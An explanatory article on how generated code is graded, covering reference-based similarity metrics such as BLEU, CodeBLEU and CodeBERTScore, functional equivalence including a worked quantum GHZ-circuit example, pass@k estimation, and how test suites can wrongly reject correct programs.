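# Judging generated code by what it does: reference matching, functional equivalence and structural difference

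## What it means for two programs to do the same thing

Developers measure how well an AI model writes code by giving it programming tasks and scoring the results automatically. The scoring usually compares the new code with an existing solution or runs the tests that came with that solution, and either method can fail a program that works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clear example. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. Pyreverse ignored type hints (notes declaring what kind of value a variable holds), and a user asked for the diagrams to include them. The original change added a helper function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions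 that name, but the tests import it. A model can fix the diagrams perfectly, use a different function name, and fail with an import error before any test in the file runs.

The problem persists in newer benchmarks. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests enforce details that the prompt leaves out.

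### Reference solutions, graders and their errors

The original programmer's fix is an example of a **reference solution**, the stored program or circuit that evaluators compare with a generated one. The **grader** is the procedure that decides whether the generated program passes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for every task, because a solution that passes shows that the task is solvable and that the grader is set up properly.

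A grader makes a **false rejection** when it scores a correct program as wrong, and a **false acceptance** when it scores a wrong program as correct. Much of the literature, including *SWE-Cycle* (2026), calls these false negatives and false positives.

False rejections are easy to mistake for failures of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite for coding agents that rebuild working software from old code and written requirements. While building and auditing the suite, the researchers found 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. They had first blamed the model in all but one case. False acceptances are probably less rare than these counts suggest, because people usually have no reason to investigate a bad program that passes, as they do when a good one fails.

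### Looking alike and behaving alike

A **structural difference** is a difference in how two programs are built: the names they use, the order of their steps, their algorithm or, in a quantum circuit, their gates. It may or may not change what the programs do. Two programs are **functionally equivalent** when they behave the same on every input the task allows, in every respect that matters for the task.

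*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) includes three small functions whose similarity in appearance does not match their similarity in behaviour. Each is meant to check whether a string is a palindrome. The first compares each character with its mirror image and returns False as soon as two differ. The second is identical except that it returns False when the two characters are equal, so it gives wrong answers. The third compares the string with its own reverse in one line. On a scale of textual and structural similarity that runs up to 1, the first function scores 0.99 against the second and 0.48 against the third, while the corresponding scores for similarity of behaviour are 0.00 and 1.00.

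The 0.00 is slightly misleading. Given "abc", the first function and the broken one both return False, though the broken one does so by accident, because the middle letter equals itself. Anyone who tested only three-letter non-palindromes would conclude that the two functions behave the same way.

So a claim of equivalence needs two things filled in. Write D for the set of allowed inputs, and O(P, x) for whatever an observer records when program P runs on input x. Then P and Q are equivalent when

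O(P, x) = O(Q, x) for every x in D.

People choose D and O; they are not properties of the programs. Adding inputs to D or recording more detail in O can separate programs that were previously equivalent, but it can never make non-equivalent programs equivalent.

Whether two programs are equivalent depends partly on D, the set of inputs the task allows. Suppose that two functions return the largest number in a list, but on an empty list one crashes and the other returns nothing. They are equivalent only if the task guarantees a non-empty list. Dristi and Dwyer had a language model work out what restrictions each task placed on its inputs, and checked those restrictions by hand. They then compared each pair of programs on 1,000 to 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Without the restrictions, some pairs could have been judged different because of inputs the task was never meant to allow.

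The choice of O matters just as much, and sorting is the standard illustration. Insertion sort puts items one at a time into their place in a growing sorted list. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. Both return the same sorted list. *A cost-aware logical framework* (Niu, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal language for proofs about programs in which every comparison between two items adds to a running count. An extra assumption turns the counting off, and under it one can prove the equation "insertion sort = merge sort". Without that assumption the equation fails, because the two algorithms make different numbers of comparisons. Its follow-up, *Decalf* (2023), gives upper bounds of n² comparisons for insertion sort on a list of n items and n log₂ n for merge sort, or a million and roughly ten thousand for a thousand items. The two programs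 should count as the same for a task that asks only for a sorted list, but perhaps not for one with a tight time limit.

Precision is part of O too. Anthropic reports that a grader for the CORE-Bench benchmark penalised the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Whether those are the same answer depends on how many digits the task needs, and a grader that compares every digit implicitly treats them all as necessary. The pyreverse tests similarly made the name of a helper function part of O by checking it.

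A program can differ from the reference solution in behaviour, not just in structure, and still be correct, because the reference may be wrong or the task may permit several answers. In the software-rebuilding project, three models independently produced foreign-currency figures that matched each other to the last bit but contradicted the reference. The reference turned out to contain a scale factor that the specification never defined. Under *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, a departure from the reference is not a defect if the behaviour satisfies the specification, which is "the oracle of record". Equivalence to the reference is therefore good evidence of correctness only if the reference is correct, and a lack of equivalence is weaker evidence of a mistake.

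### The quantum background

The choice of D and O is harder to ignore with quantum circuits, because an observer can never read the machine's full state.

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A **qubit** has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ means "the state that corresponds to 0" and the **amplitudes** α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. **Measurement in the computational basis**, the standard kind, returns 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|² (Watrous, 2025, *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*). Four qubits have sixteen basis states, 0000 to 1111, each with its own amplitude, and the probability of measuring each state is again the squared absolute value of its amplitude.

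Gates change the amplitudes. Three are enough for what follows:

- **H**, the Hadamard gate, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.
- **Z** leaves |0⟩ alone and turns |1⟩ into −|1⟩.
- **CNOT** acts on two qubits, a control and a target, and flips the target if the control is 1. "CNOT 0-1" has qubit 0 as control and qubit 1 as target.

When a state is a sum of several terms, a gate acts on each term separately. A circuit without measurements therefore multiplies the input state by a single matrix, called its **unitary**. A matrix U is unitary if U†U is the identity, where U† is U with its rows and columns swapped and every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. For four qubits, U is a 16 × 16 matrix, and each column gives the output for one basis input. The unitary therefore determines what the circuit does to every input, including those that a given task never uses.

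Multiplying a whole quantum state by a number e^{iθ}, which has absolute value 1, changes no measurement probability, and later gates carry the factor along unchanged. No experiment can detect this factor, which is called a **global phase**. The same holds for entire circuits. *Quantum Circuits Are Just a Phase* (2025) states that two unitaries U and V have indistinguishable measurable effects when U = e^{iθ}V.

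A **relative phase** affects only some of the terms. The states (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 differ by a relative phase, and a Z gate turns either into the other. Measured directly, both give 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so a grader that records only those results cannot distinguish them. But with an H gate before the measurement, the first state always gives 0 and the second always gives 1. The minus sign therefore makes no difference if the qubit is measured immediately, but it may matter if the qubit goes into a longer computation.

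### Two circuits for one state

*QuanBench* (Guo, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a benchmark of quantum programming tasks, presents two short programs that prepare the four-qubit Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state, (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2. Measuring it gives four zeros or four ones, with equal probability.

Both programs begin with H on qubit 0. The first, the chain circuit, then applies CNOT 0-1, CNOT 1-2 and CNOT 2-3. The second, the branched circuit, applies CNOT 0-1, CNOT 0-2 and CNOT 2-3. They differ only in the control of the middle CNOT, which is qubit 1 in the chain circuit and qubit 0 in the branched circuit.

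The QuanBench paper's text describes the second circuit as a star in which qubit 0 controls every CNOT, but the printed code ends with CNOT 2-3. A true star would prepare the same state from 0000, so the slip doesn't affect the paper's argument. The two circuits would, however, act differently on inputs where qubit 2 starts as 1.

The table shows the state after each gate in the printed circuits for two different inputs, with qubit 0 written leftmost. Every entry is an equal superposition, so "0000 + 1000" means (|0000⟩ + |1000⟩)/√2.

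| After this gate | Chain, from 0000 | Branched, from 0000 | Chain, from 0100 | Branched, from 0100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H on qubit 0 | 0000 + 1000 | 0000 + 1000 | 0100 + 1100 | 0100 + 1100 |
| CNOT 0-1 | 0000 + 1100 | 0000 + 1100 | 0100 + 1000 | 0100 + 1000 |
| CNOT 1-2 (chain) or 0-2 (branched) | 0000 + 1110 | 0000 + 1110 | 0110 + 1000 | 0100 + 1010 |
| CNOT 2-3 | 0000 + 1111 | 0000 + 1111 | 0111 + 1000 | 0100 + 1011 |

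Starting from 0000, the two circuits pass through the same states at every step. After CNOT 0-1, qubits 0 and 1 hold the same value in each term, so either can control the next gate with the same result. Starting from 0100, qubits 0 and 1 hold opposite values at that point, so the next gate's result depends on which one controls it. The chain circuit ends in a state that measures as 0111 or 1000, and the branched circuit in one that measures as 0100 or 1011. These states share no outcomes, and the difference doesn't involve phase. By the same reasoning, the circuits agree on the eight basis inputs where qubit 1 starts as 0 and disagree on the eight where it starts as 1.

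Readers who want to check this in Qiskit, the IBM toolkit in which Guo and colleagues wrote the programs, need to enter the input that separates the two circuits in the table as 0010. Qiskit puts qubit 0 on the right, as IBM's *Bit-ordering in the Qiskit SDK* explains, so 0100 sets qubit 2, and the circuits agree on that input.

Whether the two circuits are equivalent depends on the task. If the task is to prepare a GHZ state from qubits that all start at 0, D contains one input and the circuits are equivalent. Guo and colleagues have this task in mind when they call the two constructions functionally equivalent. If the task is to write a component for a larger circuit, where qubit 1 may arrive in any state, the circuits are not equivalent, and swapping one for the other would be a bug. Slim, Hamieh and colleagues (2026) make correctness depend on the task in *QuanBench+*, a successor benchmark.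 They count a solution as correct if it produces the required measurement statistics under the inputs and measurement scheme that the prompt specifies, and they call circuits that solve the same task in this sense "task-equivalent".

### What a grader can compare

Evaluators can judge a generated program in five main ways. They can compare text and structure, and by that standard the two GHZ programs are nearly identical because they differ by one digit. They can test the program by running it on chosen inputs and checking what it returns. For a quantum circuit, they can compare the whole operation, or unitary, which covers every input, including 0100. They can also compare only the measured outputs, starting from the input the task specifies. Or they can check whether the program conforms to a **contract**, a written definition of the task's inputs, required behaviour, tolerance and any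 required construction, derived from the task rather than from a stored solution.

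## The case for scoring likeness to a reference, and how it misjudges correct code

Comparing text and structure takes the least work of the five methods, because nobody has to run the program or write tests for it. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) points out that few datasets have tests, because people must write them by hand for each task, and that anyone who runs a model's code should isolate it in case it does damage. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) adds that testing is especially hard in niche languages such as Verilog, which engineers use to design chips, and COBOL, an old business language.

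Similarity scores can also give partial credit. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request to remove the None values from a dictionary `d`. One model writes `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))` and another writes `list(d.values())`. Both fail any test. The `dict` attempt has the right idea, but it has one closing bracket too many, and `if v` would also remove zeros and empty strings. A programmer could fix both faults in a minute. The `list` attempt returns every value, including the Nones. A score that separates the two is useful to someone who plans to edit the result. It also helps developers of small models, which may pass too few tests for pass rates to distinguish them.

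A text comparison works in any programming language and on fragments that don't run. Sometimes people want to measure likeness itself. For example, *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) applies the same scores to copied code.

### From BLEU to CodeBLEU

Machine translation researchers had this problem first. A sentence has many good translations, and having people judge every output of every system is slow. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which scores a translation by how much of its wording also appears in reference translations. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) credits BLEU with speeding up the whole field, because developers could tune their systems automatically. Code generation researchers then adopted BLEU.

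To compute BLEU, one first splits both texts into tokens, which for code are names, operators, brackets and so on. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts no more often than the reference contains it, so repeating a matching token earns nothing extra. Then

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + w_N ln p_N).

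Usually N is 4 and every weight is 1/4, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's. Without the penalty, a short fragment copied from the reference could get a perfect score.

Ren and colleagues argued that BLEU ignores what is special about code: a small set of keywords, a tree structure, and a meaning that leaves no room for ambiguity. Their replacement is a weighted sum of four scores:

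CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df.

BLEU_weight repeats the comparison of single tokens but gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. Match_ast compares syntax trees, and Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variables each value comes from. The four weights add up to 1.

### A wrong palindrome check that outscores a correct one

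Suppose the reference solution for a palindrome check in Python is `return s == s[::-1]`, where `s[::-1]` is the string `s` reversed. One candidate is `return s != s[::-1]`, which gives the wrong answer for every string. Another is `return s == ''.join(reversed(s))`, which reverses the string in a different way and is always correct.

If every name, number, operator and punctuation mark counts as one token, as does the empty string `''`, the reference has ten tokens: `return`, `s`, `==`, `s`, `[`, `:`, `:`, `-`, `1` and `]`. The wrong candidate shares nine of its ten tokens and seven of its nine adjacent pairs with the reference. The correct candidate shares four of its twelve tokens (`return`, `s`, `==` and the second `s`) and two of its eleven adjacent pairs (`return s` and `s ==`).

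No run of four tokens in the correct candidate matches the reference, so p₄ is zero, which makes the whole geometric mean zero. This is a slightly unfair test of BLEU, because Papineni and colleagues designed it for whole test sets, where counts are pooled across many texts and zeros are rare. Software that scores single programs often replaces the zero with a small number, but the correct candidate still comes out far behind.

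The result does depend on how the code is split into tokens. *CFCEval* (2025) warns that an entire line of code without spaces can become one token. If these three lines are split only at spaces, each has four tokens. Both candidates then share three tokens with the reference, but the correct candidate shares more pairs (two of three, against one of three), which reverses the ranking.

With the finer tokens, CodeBLEU's keyword weighting scores the wrong candidate 13/14 and the correct one 8/16. The weighting raises the correct program's score because that program contains `return`. But it also lowers the penalty for the actual mistake, because `!=` is an operator, not a keyword, and now accounts for one part in 14 instead of one in 10.

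For the syntax score, a parser turns each program into a tree. The return statement is at the top, the comparison is below it, and the things compared are below that. Match_ast is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves first, because names shouldn't matter. But Tree-sitter, the parser they use, also puts operators in leaves, so removing them erases the difference between `==` and `!=`, and the wrong candidate gets full marks. The correct candidate scores zero because every remaining subtree of the reference either contains the slice `[::-1]` or lies inside it, and the correct candidate has no slice.

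Ren and colleagues added data flow to catch mistakes that the other parts miss. In their example, a function computes the mean of an array but returns x instead of y. BLEU is 95.47 out of 100 and the syntax score is 100, but the data-flow score drops because the returned value comes from a different variable. The data-flow score doesn't catch `!=` written for `==`, because that change doesn't affect where any value comes from. All three palindrome lines use only the variable s, and each uses it twice, so both candidates get full marks for data flow.

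| | Wrong: `return s != s[::-1]` | Correct: `return s == ''.join(reversed(s))` |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single tokens | 9 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Matching pairs | 7 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| Matching runs of three | 5 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Matching runs of four | 4 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Weighted keywords | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Syntax tree | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Data flow | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.91 | 0.38 |

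Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1 for each of the two text scores and 0.4 for each of the others, which gives totals of 0.96 and 0.45.

A bigger change of algorithm also lowers the data-flow score. The looping palindrome function from the previous section has an index variable `i` that the one-line version lacks. Counting one flow for each occurrence of a variable, as Ren and colleagues do in their worked example, the loop has eight flows, and the one-line version reproduces three of them. The score depends on which of these two correct programs is the reference. If it is the loop, the one-line version scores 3/8, or 0.38. If it is the one-line version, the loop scores 3/3, or 1.00, because the formula divides by the number of flows in the reference and ignores any extra flows in the program being scored.

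### What the early validation studies measured

Ren and colleagues asked ten programmers to rate the output of several code-writing systems from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with the automatic scores. On the task of writing Java from a description, the correlation with the ratings was 0.977 for CodeBLEU and 0.967 for BLEU. One can reproduce the correlations from the published averages, which means that each data point is a whole system, and there are only four points for two of the tasks and three for the third. The results are evidence that CodeBLEU can put a few systems of very different quality in the right order, but they are little evidence that it can grade a single program.

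The bug-fixing task, which had three systems, shows that a high score can mean little. All three systems scored above 90 on BLEU and above 80 on CodeBLEU, but their average ratings were between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. A buggy function and its repaired version are almost the same text, so a system that changed nothing would probably score well too. On this task, the number of exact matches with the reference tracked the ratings better than CodeBLEU did, although Ren and colleagues consider exact matching too strict in general.

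In a larger check in 2022, Evtikhiev and colleagues had sixteen programmers grade 2,860 short Python snippets from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Most of the snippets were five models' answers to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the rest were reference answers. One question asked how to join a list of strings. A model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which got a BLEU score of 48 out of 100 even though it doesn't join the strings and gets the list wrong.

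The averages were misleading too. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, scored 33.0 on BLEU and an older kind of system scored 33.1, while the programmers' grades, converted to the same 0–100 scale, were 60 and 40. To get more comparisons, Evtikhiev and colleagues made artificial models by swapping some of a model's answers for better or worse ones. For every pair of models, they checked whether each metric led to the same conclusion as the human grades, either that one model was better or that there was no clear difference. BLEU led to a different conclusion for 18% of pairs, CodeBLEU for 17%, and ChrF, a translation metric that compares runs of characters, for 8%. So CodeBLEU's use of syntax trees and data flow added almost nothing, at least on snippets that were mostly one line long. The researchers advised against trusting any difference smaller than five points on this dataset, at a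 time when papers were claiming progress based on much smaller ones.

### Three attempted repairs

Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel designed *CrystalBLEU* (2022) to ignore the many n-grams that two unrelated programs share only because both are in the same language, such as Java. The *CrystalBLEU* software counts all n-grams of one to four tokens in a large body of code, discards the k most common (500 in its example), and computes BLEU on the rest. Eghbali and Pradel reported that this separated similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as earlier scores did. CrystalBLEU is still in use; for example, *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares models that write driving scenarios for simulators, reports it with k = 500 alongside the share of scripts that compile.

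Discarding common n-grams doesn't help a correct program that is built differently from the reference, and may lower its score. In the palindrome example, the correct candidate overlaps with the reference only in `return s ==`, which is very common in Python. Discarding common n-grams would remove much of that overlap but keep the wrong candidate's match on the rarer `[::-1]`.

Zhou and colleagues designed CodeBERTScore to compare the meanings of tokens rather than their spellings. It uses CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, to turn each token into a vector that also reflects the surrounding tokens. It then pairs each token in one program with the most similar token in the other. Averaging the similarities of these best matches over the generated program's tokens gives a precision P, and averaging them over the reference's tokens gives a recall R. The final score is either 2PR/(P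 + R) or a version that puts more weight on recall. Different names for the same thing can therefore match. In one of their examples, `math.sqrt(x)` partially matches `x ** 0.5`, which also computes a square root.

Another of their examples, which is less reassuring, presents `os.rmdir(folder)` and `shutil.rmtree(folder)` as two ways to delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` works only on an empty folder, while `shutil.rmtree` also deletes everything inside, so mixing them up could delete someone's files. The vectors reflect where programmers use the two calls, and calls used in similar places can do different jobs. Zhou and colleagues also leave punctuation out of the comparison, except for arithmetic operators. Read literally, that rule drops `==` and `!=`, so the one wrong token in the palindrome example would affect the score only through its neighbours' vectors.

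Still, CodeBERTScore did somewhat better than its predecessors when Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with test results on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. They used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. In Python, τ was 0.42 for CodeBERTScore, 0.39 for BLEU and 0.37 for CodeBLEU. This means that, given one program that passes the tests and one that fails them, CodeBERTScore ranks the passing program higher about 71% of the time and CodeBLEU about 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Ghoummaid and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 and found similar values, 0.46 for CodeBERTScore and 0.39 for CodeBLEU.

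CodeScore, by Yihong Dong and colleagues, goes furthest from text matching. They trained a language model on programs with known test results to predict what share of the tests a new program would pass. According to Ghoummaid and colleagues, the model can work from the reference solution, the task description or both. It can score a new program without running tests, but some of the work of testing remains because the training data must include test results.

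### When looks and behaviour come apart

Programs that resemble the reference are often more likely to be correct, so a score that measures only resemblance can still correlate with correctness. Testing whether a score responds to resemblance or correctness requires incorrect programs that closely resemble the reference and correct ones that don't. Dristi and Dwyer built a collection of both, called LoCaL, for "Looks Can Lie".

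They started from 464 problems in four existing benchmarks. To get wrong programs that look right, they used MutPy, a tool that makes one small change at a time, such as deleting an arithmetic operator or making a loop run zero times. To get correct programs that look different, they asked GPT-4 to make the reference solutions faster. One of the benchmarks, PIE, already came with slow and fast versions of each program. This produced 3,117 pairs, 2,652 with a MutPy change and 465 with an optimisation.

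Each pair's label is the share of generated inputs on which the two outputs matched, averaged over five runs. This kind of comparison is called differential fuzzing. Dristi and Dwyer also gave each pair a surface similarity, the average of a syntax-tree score and a text score based on edit distance. The MutPy pairs averaged 0.92 for surface similarity and 0.09 for the label, while the optimised pairs averaged 0.64 and 0.985.

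Before turning to LoCaL itself, Dristi and Dwyer ran a simpler test on 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs from PIE. Since both programs in every pair do the same thing, a good measure of behaviour should give all the pairs the same high score. Any link between the scores and surface similarity is therefore a fault, which they call surface bias. The rank correlation between score and surface similarity was 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. CodeBLEU's correlation is partly built in, because CodeBLEU and the surface measure both use syntax-tree matching. CodeBERTScore doesn't use it, so its correlation can't be explained this way. CrystalBLEU's correlation might have been higher if it hadn't so often discarded almost all the overlap and returned zero.

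The next test measured distinguishability, the ratio Eghbali and Pradel had used to show that CrystalBLEU was better. It divides a metric's average score for equivalent pairs by its average score for non-equivalent pairs, so a ratio above 1 counts as a success. Eghbali and Pradel had made their non-equivalent pairs by matching solutions to different problems. Dristi and Dwyer first made 100 pairs the same way, then replaced them with 100 MutPy pairs whose outputs disagreed on every input. They repeated this ten times with new samples.

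| Metric | Score, equivalent pairs | Score, unrelated pairs | Score, similar-looking wrong pairs | Distinguishability, unrelated pairs | Distinguishability, similar-looking wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

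CrystalBLEU went from best to worst. It is very good at distinguishing programs that solve different problems, but grading rarely requires this, since nearly every program being graded is an attempt at the right problem. All four metrics ended up below 1, meaning they gave higher scores to programs that were wrong on every input than to correct ones.

The sizes of these ratios should be read with caution, because distinguishability is easy to inflate. Zhou and colleagues had already shown this by raising CodeBERTScore to a high enough power, which increased its ratio from 9.56 to 120,000 without improving the metric. But the fall from above 1 to below 1 is harder to dismiss, because it reflects which group got the higher scores.

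The errors on LoCaL's optimised pairs alone are the most relevant to correct code that a grader might reject. CodeBLEU was off by 0.67 on average and CrystalBLEU by 0.87. Since the labels were close to 1, CodeBLEU was giving correct programs roughly 0.3 and CrystalBLEU roughly 0.1. CodeScore's error was 0.36. CodeBERTScore had the lowest error, 0.16, but only because it gives high scores to nearly everything. Its error on the MutPy pairs was 0.90, the highest of the four.

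LoCaL is deliberately hard, so its error rates don't estimate how often these metrics fail in ordinary use. About 85% of the pairs contain a MutPy change, and real models make many mistakes that are less subtle. The correct programs are also a narrow sample, because most are GPT-4's answers to a request for faster code. A model that solves a task from scratch may differ from the reference in other ways, and perhaps more.

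Dristi and Dwyer also tried to fix CodeScore by retraining it. They kept the training set at 2,026 pairs and replaced a growing share of them with pairs from LoCaL, holding back those based on PIE for testing. The average error on the held-back pairs fell from 0.46 with no LoCaL pairs in training to 0.22 with 10% and 0.07 with 100%. On CodeScore's original kind of data, the error rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

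That is a big improvement, but the model may have simply reversed its old bias and learned to treat close resemblance to the reference as a sign of wrong code. It could do well on LoCaL that way, because most pairs that look nearly identical there are wrong and most that look different are right. The held-back pairs follow the same pattern, so they can't rule this out. It would help to test the retrained model on copies of the reference with one variable renamed, which look nearly identical and are correct.

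### CodeBLEU for quantum programs

Similarity scores are still in use despite all this. Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations, more than used any of the other three metrics. In *PennySynth*, Shao, Innan and colleagues (2026) extended CodeBLEU to quantum programming by adapting it to PennyLane, a Python library for quantum circuits. The PennySynth system looks up relevant PennyLane examples and gives them to a language model before the model writes its program.

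The adapted score gives triple weight to tokens that begin with `qml.`, the prefix for PennyLane operations. It also replaces the data-flow part with a measure of overlap between the two programs. For each program, Shao and colleagues collect a set K of the gate names, device types and kinds of measurement that appear in it. They then divide the number of items the two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two combined.

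K records which gates a program uses but not which qubits they act on. The GHZ chain circuit from the previous section applies H to qubit 0, followed by three CNOTs. If the first CNOT has its control and target swapped, the circuit no longer prepares the GHZ state, but K is the same, so this part of the score is still 1. In contrast, replacing each CNOT with a controlled-Z gate that has an H on the target before and after it is standard and exact, but K then contains controlled-Z instead of CNOT. If the device and the measurement are unchanged, the two sets share three of their five distinct items, so the correct circuit scores 0.6 on this part.

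Shao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. They scored four systems on eleven challenges from QHack, a PennyLane coding competition, using each challenge's official template as the reference. Gemini 2.0 Flash without retrieved examples had the highest adapted CodeBLEU score, 0.531, although few of its programs worked. PennySynth scored 0.522, and its underlying model scored 0.480 without retrieval. The templates leave some functions for the contestant to fill in, so a program can follow a template closely and still get those functions wrong.

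Shao and colleagues also compared programs from different systems. On the GHZ_inn challenge, the model solved the task without help but failed when PennySynth gave it a retrieved example, which led it to a slightly different circuit layout. The working and failing programs had a similarity of 0.752. On another challenge, the two programs had a similarity of only 0.237, and only the one written with retrieved examples worked. They treat the similarity scores as supporting evidence and rank the systems by whether their programs pass the tests.

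## The case for running tests, and how tests can still demand the reference's details

A test runs the generated program on a chosen input and checks the output. The result doesn't depend on the program's names, steps or algorithm, so tests separate the two palindrome candidates from the previous section. `return s != s[::-1]` gives False for "level" and True for "abc", so it fails both tests. The version that uses `reversed` passes both, although CodeBLEU scored it 0.38 and the wrong one 0.91. A **test suite** is a set of such inputs with checks on the outputs, and a program usually has to pass every check.

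In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for grading generated code by running tests. Perhaps the most convincing reason, they wrote, was that programmers already judge each other's code this way, since most teams accept a change only once it passes tests. They also argued that comparison with a reference can't account for the huge number of other programs that do the same thing. When they computed BLEU scores for Codex's answers, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

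Researchers translating code between programming languages had already begun to grade it by running tests. Chen and colleagues used the same method for functions written from short descriptions, and released HumanEval for this purpose. They wrote the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which includes many solutions to well-known programming puzzles. Each task has 7.7 tests on average. They ran the programs in a sandbox isolated from the host computer and the network. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and GPT-3, the general language model it came from, solved none.

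### Deriving pass@k

A model can give a different answer each time, so evaluators often report **pass@k**, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the grader. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating a larger number n of programs for each task (200 in their experiments), counting the c programs that pass, and calculating how often a random choice of k from those n would include a pass. They do this because generating only k programs per task and checking whether any of them passes gives results that vary a lot from run to run.

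There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate for one task is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose that a model writes five programs, of which two pass, and k is 2. There are ten possible pairs, and three of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

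Computing 1 − (1 − 2/5)² = 0.64 from the pass rate of 2/5 gives too low a value, because it is equivalent to putting the first program back before drawing the second, so the same failing program can come up twice.

The longer formula is right on average, whatever n is. Let p be the true chance that a single program passes. All k programs in a given group fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of groups in which every program fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. For example, if p = 1/2 and n = k = 2, the true answer is 0.75. The model gets zero, one or two passes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1 for these outcomes, which average 0.75 when weighted by their probabilities. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625.

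Codex solved 70.2% of tasks when it had 100 attempts at each, but a user would need tests to pick out the program that works. Codex-S, a version trained further on correct functions, produced at least one passing program in 100 attempts on 77.5% of tasks. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program with the highest average probability per token, it passed on 44.5% of tasks.

A large k also gives a weak test suite more chances to pass a wrong program. If a model can't solve a task, but 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 63%.

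### Checking a property instead of an answer

Running a program doesn't settle what to compare its output with. Suppose that a task asks for any two indices whose values in a list add up to a target. For the list [1, 9, 4, 6] and the target 10, the reference solution returns [0, 1], and someone turns that into a test:

```python
result = find_pair([1, 9, 4, 6], 10)
assert result == [0, 1]
```

This rejects [1, 0], which is the same pair in the other order. Sorting the result first would fix that case, but the test would still reject [2, 3], which is also correct because 4 + 6 = 10. The test runs the program and never looks at its text, yet it demands the reference's choice among several right answers. A check of the required property accepts all of them:

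```python
nums = [1, 9, 4, 6]
i, j = find_pair(nums.copy(), 10)
assert 0 <= i < len(nums) and 0 <= j < len(nums)
assert i != j
assert nums[i] + nums[j] == 10
```

Each line rules out a different mistake. Without `i != j`, a program could pass by returning [0, 0] for a list that starts with 5. The range check excludes negative indices, which Python counts from the end of the list. The copy catches programs that sort the list they receive and return positions in the sorted version. Those wrong positions would pass if the test read the values from the sorted list.

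Property checks are easy to make too weak. If a test for a sorting task checks only that the output is in order, it will accept a program that always returns an empty list, so it must also check that the output contains the same items as the input. Some properties also take a lot of computation to check. For example, confirming that a route between two cities is the shortest is harder than confirming that it connects them. The grader can instead take the shortest length from the reference solution and accept any valid route of that length.

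### Other ways a test can demand the reference's details

The most obvious details a test can demand are names, such as `get_annotation` in the pyreverse task. A test can also demand the exact text of an error or warning message. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on a complaint that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignores its `copy` argument. A reasonable programmer might make the argument work, but the original developers chose to phase it out, and the test requires a warning with their exact wording, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24. They settled on that wording in a discussion that the model never sees.

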